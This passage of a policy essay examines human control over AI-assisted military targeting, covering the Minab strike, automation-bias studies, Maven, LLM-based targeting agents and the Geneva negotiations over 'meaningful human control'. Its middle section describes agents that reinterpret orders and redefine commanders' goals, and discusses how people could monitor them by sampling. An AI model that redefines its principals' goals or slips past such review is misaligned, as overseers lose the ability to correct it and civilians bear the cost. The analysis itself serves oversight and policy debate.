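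Minab supports the broad view's diagnosis. The crew that launches a Tomahawk works from coordinates and cannot see a playground at the target, so the people who maintained and checked the list had far more power to save the children. The case also counts against assuming that control will be good at the earlier stages because they have more staff and time, since the staff had years to correct the mistake and did not.

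### What human approval is worth

Congress took up the question at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the concerns. The witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they told members human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI.

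Approval gives a person control over a recommendation only if that person could realistically have refused it. Wilbanks and Chappell make a similar point about the Senate bills, which require people to review or authorise uses of force but do not specify how much time, information and independence the reviewers need. An officer who must approve hundreds of targets before dawn, using only the software's summary, is not in a good position to refuse any of them.

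But the shortage of time is partly a choice. Checking each of 1,000 targets for fifteen minutes would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. An air force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day could probably find that many reviewers, although some checks need specialists and take much longer. If it can't, it can strike fewer targets. A commander who sets a tempo faster than the reviewers can handle is making a decision about human control, even if nobody records it as one.

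In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states adopt rules. This would remove the problem of people approving AI targeting recommendations without real scrutiny. But it could be hard to decide when a system counts as the "basis" for a decision. A program that nominates a building clearly does, but it is less clear whether a program that translates an intercepted message does, since it may supply the decisive fact without recommending anything.

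### Experiments on deference

Automation bias would make approval less valuable even if reviewers had enough time. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this in two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants in a drone simulation briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

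The participants did not know that the advice was random, and it is reasonable to listen to a second opinion when your own memory is uncertain. But an officer who has seen a poor image for a few seconds is in much the same position. Without good independent evidence, an officer who takes a second look will tend to agree with the recommendation.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than before, so the fact that they have been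 trained is weak evidence that they will rely on AI appropriately.

Participants in both studies were members of the public, not trained targeting staff. The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites used a more realistic military task and produced a similar result. Professionals might resist bad advice better because they know what a launcher looks like, but they might also become less likely to resist it after months in which the system was nearly always right.

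The harm done by deferring to the software depends on how accurate it is. In early tests, Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to around 30 percent in snow. An analyst who deferred to that version would have made far more mistakes. Air Force Times traces these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models. If a newer version is better than the analysts, deferring to it will usually reduce mistakes, but human approval then adds hardly any protection against the remaining errors.

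### Agents that interpret orders

Newer software could choose which questions to ask as well as answer them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) is about agents built around large language models. Such an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. For example, a commander might ask which of several trucks may contain a hostage. The agent could search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothing and answer with a probability. With older software, programmers would have had to anticipate the request.

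Davidovic models her account on Lattice, a command system from the defence company Anduril, though she knows of no public evidence that a language model runs it. She has better evidence of the Pentagon's intentions. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon set out to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It then offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in ordinary language.

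She argues that the features that make these agents useful also move decisions from people to software:

- *Initiative.* The agent determines when it has enough data, when to send another sensor and when to consult a person. Programmers can write rules for this, but the language model may still have to interpret them.
- *Interpretation.* It works out what a vague order or a conflicting report means. If a drone shows four vehicles and an intercepted message mentions fuel for six, the agent may treat the gap as a sign that two are hidden.
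- *Pursuit of goals.* An agent with orders to maintain air superiority over a sector sets its own smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it partly redefines what the commander wanted.
- *Memory.* It adjusts to experience. If shade from trees once altered the colour of a certain vehicle, the agent may accept a less confident match next time. Two situations that look the same to an observer can then produce different results.

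Her standard for human judgment is deliberately modest. Human judgment must be part of the explanation, in the ordinary sense, of why the outcome occurred. How data is selected and combined largely explains why a force strikes one target and not another. If an AI agent selects and combines the data, she concludes, the people around it no longer exercise the context-appropriate judgment and control that the draft text of the Geneva talks requires.

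When AI recommends a target, a person still decides whether to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proves the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the officer withheld explains why the man was charged.

The comparison is a reason to doubt that final approval is a sufficient safeguard. Commanders have always depended on what their analysts chose to show them, as Ekelhof's pilot did above the clouds, but somebody's judgment, if not the pilot's, still explained the choice of target. With an agent, there may be no such person. The argument therefore damages the broad view more than the others, because the broad view excuses the pilot from judging on the grounds that people earlier in the process have already judged.

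Two other replies are stronger than Davidovic allows. The first is that the intentions of the people who designed and tested the agent can explain its strikes. She answers that these intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has rewritten its goals and revised its memory. Her answer is convincing for an agent that can act freely across a whole campaign, but less so for one that may only compare images within a fixed area, because the designers' choices still explain most of what that agent does.

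The other reply is that people can oversee the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks that only another AI system could keep up. This is probably true if every recommendation must be checked, but people can check a sample. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's recommendations are wrong. A random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of containing at least one error. If the reviewers can recognise errors, they will probably discover that the agent makes mistakes. They will not learn which of the unchecked targets are wrong, so sampling helps a commander decide whether to trust the agent but cannot replace verifying a particular house.

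Davidovic thinks armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends new testing methods, fixed rules that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. She also wants policymakers to rely less on human judgment as a safeguard where it has become "window dressing". This advice is honest about the weakness of the human check, but it is risky because a government could drop the check and never carry out the testing.

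### The case for decision support

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises supporters' argument that these systems improve commanders' awareness and reduce the mental burden on staff. Commanders can exercise little judgment over what a report describes if they cannot find the report. For example, a system that connected the databases might have shown the missed note about Minab to the person who approved the target.

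Software might also have caught the mistake directly. Albergotti argues that a closer analysis of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike, and cites Reuters' discovery that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. If CNN's sources are right, the existing software did raise a warning, and its output was better than the human decision to ignore it. A rule that made the warning harder to bypass might then have saved more lives than requiring another person to approve the strike.

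The misidentifications that CNA studied in Afghanistan are also evidence that people need the help, since they happened long before commanders had systems like Maven. Soldiers and analysts make mistakes when they are tired, rushed or frightened, so a machine should not be judged as if the human alternative were perfect.

This is better evidence that AI could help than of how much it would help. The record that would have saved a school is easy to find once everybody knows which building to check. A program that searched for civilian uses of every target would also raise false alarms, and staff who receive too many learn to ignore them. Albergotti's comparison with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, doesn't establish the size of the benefit either. Car makers can count accidents per mile, but armed forces have published no comparable count of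 wrongful strikes with and without AI.

Militaries may not always be able to produce a record of whether AI was used in a strike. When asked about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-enabled American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without records, neither supporters nor critics can show whether the software reduces or increases civilian deaths.

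Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators. This is a sensible minimum, but a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Staff who prepare 100 targets with a 2 percent error rate make two mistakes. If software halves that rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, it makes ten. Albergotti himself accepts that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

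Whether software leaves people more time to judge depends on how a command uses the hours it saves. Maven evidently saves a great deal of clerical work. A command can use that time to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and the published figures from Iran suggest that much of it went to attacking more targets. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, supports the technology but warns of "short-circuiting critical human review".

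A program that can only remove targets from a list or send them back for another look is easier to justify than one that nominates targets. Its errors may cause the force to miss a military opportunity, but they will not directly add a school to the list. A program that nominates targets needs much stronger evidence behind it, because its errors can kill people whom nobody was otherwise going to attack.

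### Treating the software as a weapon

In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande think that Directive 3000.09 leaves out the software layer where the decision to strike increasingly takes place. The directive's test for an autonomous weapon system is whether a person must still intervene. They would apply this test to the software that commands a munition as well as to the munition itself.

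Bondar and Mande's main example is Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions. A single small attack drone can require three to six people, including a commander who makes the engagement decision. Ukraine's Delta software already combines intelligence and keeps drones out of one another's way. Bondar and Mande expect such software to eventually cover the whole sequence from detection to the choice of weapon, and they want the United States to build its own version quickly. They call for wider regulation partly so that the armed forces can expand autonomy with proper testing.

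The proposal follows the logic of the existing definition, which classifies a system by what it does. If software picks a house and orders a drone to hit it, reviewing only the drone makes little sense. Including the software would subject it to the Directive's requirements for testing, training, readable displays and senior approval.

But the proposed wording would miss most of the systems in this debate. Maven recommends a target and a person approves it, so a person has intervened, however briefly. An army could keep its software outside the definition by having someone click to approve each recommendation. Bondar and Mande also say that the Directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This is much broader than their definition and would probably include Maven.

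The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including systems for operational planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a big change. He said planners now ask AI what to attack and with what, work that used to involve many specialists who checked one another. He added that it is almost impossible to see how the software reaches its answer.

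This wording covers the functions that concern supporters of the broad view, and adding an extra click would not exempt a system from it. Its weakness is the word "materially". A weather forecast can influence when aircraft fly, but few people would want a forecasting program to go through the same review as one that nominates houses as targets. William Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight of planning software but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improves.

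## How states use the two phrases in negotiations

Congress can decide by majority vote what "materially" should mean, but any of the 128 states at the Geneva talks can block a text. The wording therefore has to be acceptable to participants with views as different as those of the Red Cross and Russia. Diplomats have spent more than a decade negotiating a few words about people and machines, and the wording has changed more than their underlying disagreements have.

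### From "meaningful" to "human-machine interaction"

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three early informal meetings. Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control", suited these meetings because it let participants express concern without specifying which weapons were at fault. The United States would not adopt the phrase and kept to its own standard of appropriate human judgment. A summary of the experts' 2019 discussions, published by the United Nations, records one view that human judgments must come close in time to an attack to be "meaningful or appropriate", which puts more weight on timing than on the choice of adjective.

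States avoided both phrases when they adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. Ten had been ready since the end of 2018, as Article 36 (2019) pointed out. The only addition was paragraph (c), under which "human-machine interaction", in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The amount of interaction depends on the operational context and the weapon as a whole. The United States had used the same neutral term in the title of its 2018 working paper. Because it covers a technician testing a bomb's battery as well as a pilot using the bomb, the term alone required no army to change anything. France and Germany then presented the principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism.

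Britain's 2018 working paper *Human Machine Touchpoints* tried to define human control in more detail. It followed a weapon from political direction and research through testing, legal review and training to command and targeting, and treated each stage as a point where people exercise control. This approach treats control as a set of broad functions and extends it back to research, but a government could list every touchpoint and still exercise weak control at all of them. In 2022 Britain adopted "context-appropriate human involvement" as its own standard, and either live supervision or limits set beforehand could satisfy it.

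None of this settled how much human involvement was enough. In 2020 the chair of the talks listed six areas of agreement, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. One was that states needed to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In 2023 states told the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. The text combined the two competing terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

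Reaching Critical Will reports that in 2025 he asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether "context-appropriate" already allows for control that people exercise earlier. Delegations were still arguing about the term in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At the same meeting, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft. A working paper published by the United Nations (2025) in November called the draft a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate, although it was still "a work in progress". These states were ready to negotiate before delegations had agreed what the central phrase meant. They risked little by this, because under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)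 nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus".

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair next moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made it easier to read the phrase as a new duty that a state could decline, rather than as something the law already required of every army.

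By July 2026 the draft said in some detail what judgement and control involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four components:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal compliance and ethical considerations;
- limits on scale, type of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
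- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The munition that circles above a road without a radio link could meet the first three requirements, but would have trouble with the fourth unless a timer satisfies it. By then, the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a limit that the ICRC noted had appeared in earlier versions, including the one from December 2025.

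### Where to put the word "human"

At the final session, which began on 31 August, In den Bosch proposed reversing the phrase to read "control and human judgment". Under a further sentence, human beings exercise this control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate.

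Israel welcomed the change from "human judgment and control" because that phrase, read as one concept, suggested continuous control over a weapon in operation. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that compliance may need. A boundary programmed into a drone, for example, still restrains it when nobody is watching. Norway considered even the older wording a major concession because it preferred the term human control. Pakistan warned that "control" without "human" could suggest a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch had asked states that week to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

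The words "provided they determine" probably mattered more than the order. Norway and Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy the whole paragraph by making one good-faith determination before launch, whatever the weapon did next. Norway pointed out that the law also requires constant care, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. It supported an Irish proposal that people must remain able to put their judgments into effect during the operation.

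Singapore objected that nobody can intervene meaningfully in an air defence system when missiles arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal did not call for constant control, but that if the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. This is a good answer for air defence, where the crew can make its judgment when it turns the system on. The requirement is harder to meet for the munition above the road when an accident diverts traffic underneath it. A commander who checked the road at dusk would satisfy the chair's wording, but probably not Norway's.

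Israel thought the chair's wording already went too far, because it might require a human determination for each use. It wanted the text to require only that the use comply with the law. But as Britain pointed out, the legality of an attack depends largely on what the attacker expected, so even a rule about lawful results eventually requires someone's judgment.

In response to an American proposal, Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander who prepares diligently and then launches a weapon that nobody can stop has shown care but has no capacity. The American formula of good faith judgement and care is therefore easier to meet with such a weapon than a requirement for capacity would be.

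States also disagreed about whether the list of measures was compulsory. Canada said that the measures were not cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "where appropriate". Bangladesh complained that words such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence as "quite clever" because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate insisted that every measure was required but conceded that none set a threshold, such as a maximum area or flight time. The delegate also said that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon.

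### The September report

The experts adopted their report by consensus after the chair stopped the clock on 4 September. Its central requirement is "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. In den Bosch described the rest of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report explains how people exercise control and judgment, lists relevant measures, and covers responsibility and accountability. Under the report, states should also reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Italy added that the control may be direct or indirect.

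The report contains less than the July draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were all removed. The ICRC had called the requirement for predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters were also missing, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control.

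Human Rights Watch also objects that the scope narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law. Norway had been less concerned about a similar American proposal, because human rights law can also apply in armed conflict. The narrower scope would matter most if police used such weapons in peacetime, as the ICRC fears they might.

The report may be firmer than American policy in how it defines weapons by their autonomy. Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. The description depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. It excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets people have identified, such as a formation, but covers one that finds its own targets within a class people have chosen. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous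 weapon depends on what its users intend, so a government could more easily argue that a weapon falls outside the category of concern. The chair's reading is a statement for the record, though, and nobody has yet had to apply it to a disputed weapon.

The United States, Italy and France accepted the same text but went on using their own phrases. The United States praised the group's work on "control and human judgment", Italy spoke of "human judgment and control", and France said the report confirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

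### What each position would require

| State or body | Wording | Duty that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Control and human judgment" | Apply existing law in good faith, if necessary through measures taken before use |
| Russia | "Human control" | Whatever form of control each state chooses |
| China | A ban on a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons | Avoid weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop |
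| India | The agreed elements, built on the 2019 principles | Exchange experience, with no new legal duty for now |
| Britain | "Control and human judgment" | Make the legal judgments and put them into effect through controls on people, weapons and surroundings |
| France and Germany | "Human control", within two tiers of rules | Give up weapons entirely outside human control and regulate the others |
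| Norway and Pakistan | "Human judgment and control" | Keep the capacity to act on a judgment whenever the law requires one |
| ICRC | "Meaningful human control" | Control the effects of each attack and apply every listed measure |

Russia's position shows that a state can endorse "human control" while committing itself to little. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for compliance with the law, but said that its forms and methods should be "left up to states to decide" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States resisted the phrase "human control" for years, yet its own Directive requires tests, training and senior approval, which Russia's wording does not include.

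China's 2022 working paper treated a weapon as unacceptable only if it had five features at once. One was that nobody could end its task once it had begun. A weapon with an off switch would therefore not count as unacceptable, even if no operator would have time to use the switch. At the preparatory meeting, China supported further development of rules and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not argue for either phrase. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

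The governments that want a treaty agree more on the need to negotiate than on wording. Greece and Colombia were willing to accept the reversed phrase because the next sentence said that human beings exercise the control. Austria was blunter about the result, telling the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing.

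### Texts outside the convention

Other texts on military AI cover more than weapons but commit states to even less. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Its first version called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November 2023 revision kept "appropriate care" but dropped the reference to levels of judgment and a separate commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions. It still calls for states to train people well enough to make informed judgments and resist automation bias. Unlike the convention's text, the declaration covers programs like Maven as well as drones, but it is voluntary.

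The REAIM summits, a series on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in the same month, produced similar texts. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. It also restored the commitment on nuclear weapons. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text. Neither the United States nor China did, although the text was voluntary and its wording flexible.

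The General Assembly decides by majority, so no government can veto its resolutions. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter and human rights law apply to these weapons alongside humanitarian law, a broader position than the Geneva experts could agree on nine months later. The resolutions are not binding, but they show that the objectors in Geneva are few, though they include states that build and buy many of the weapons.

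### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts asked the convention's Review Conference to endorse their elements and decide what should follow. Support for negotiations had grown by then. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gave a higher count. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting or open to a binding instrument, so the two counts measure slightly different things.

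Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Delegates spent the last night negotiating a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

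The proposal for an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty failed. Instead, the experts got two years to draft an instrument, and they will also recommend whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Reuters quoted a diplomat from a country that wanted new law as calling it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

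The new mandate gives the group a product to deliver. Panama said in September that it doubted the value of repeating the same discussions and wanted to cut them to five days a year. The United States wanted more annual sessions, and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. That would help if the subgroups worked out, for example, how long a search in a busy area may last. But they could just as easily spend two years on technical detail without changing the legal status of the result.

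### Progress or a way to avoid limits

The vague wording may help the talks advance. The United States refused the term "human control" in March 2026 but in September accepted a text that makes control necessary for compliance with the law, as did Russia and China. States also agreed on a description of autonomous weapons after more than ten years of trying. Insisting on "meaningful human control" from the start might well have prevented these agreements.

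The other reading is that states can agree because they accept no limit by doing so. Türkiye came close to saying this on the record before the adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and requires no constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. It also read each "must" as a reference to a state's existing obligations, and a text does not constrain a government that can accept all of it on those terms.

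The second reading fits the evidence better so far, but the weakened measures matter more than the headline phrase. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was already vague in July, but the July draft would also have required an army to cap the number of engagements and leave changes of target to humans, and an inspector could check both. By September, states had dropped several of the details that would have made the phrase testable. The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" set treaty supporters back much more than the loss of "meaningful", which mattered little.

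Even an optional list can be of some use. The United States and India both want governments to exchange information on how they apply the rules. If a navy explained how it limits a missile's search, others could ask why their own limits are looser. For this to work, armed forces would have to be candid about their weapons, which they have rarely been.

States that want firmer wording have other options. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, like the one that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could require meaningful human control over every attack and define that control strictly. The United States and Russia would almost certainly not join, so their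 forces would remain free to use the weapons it prohibited.
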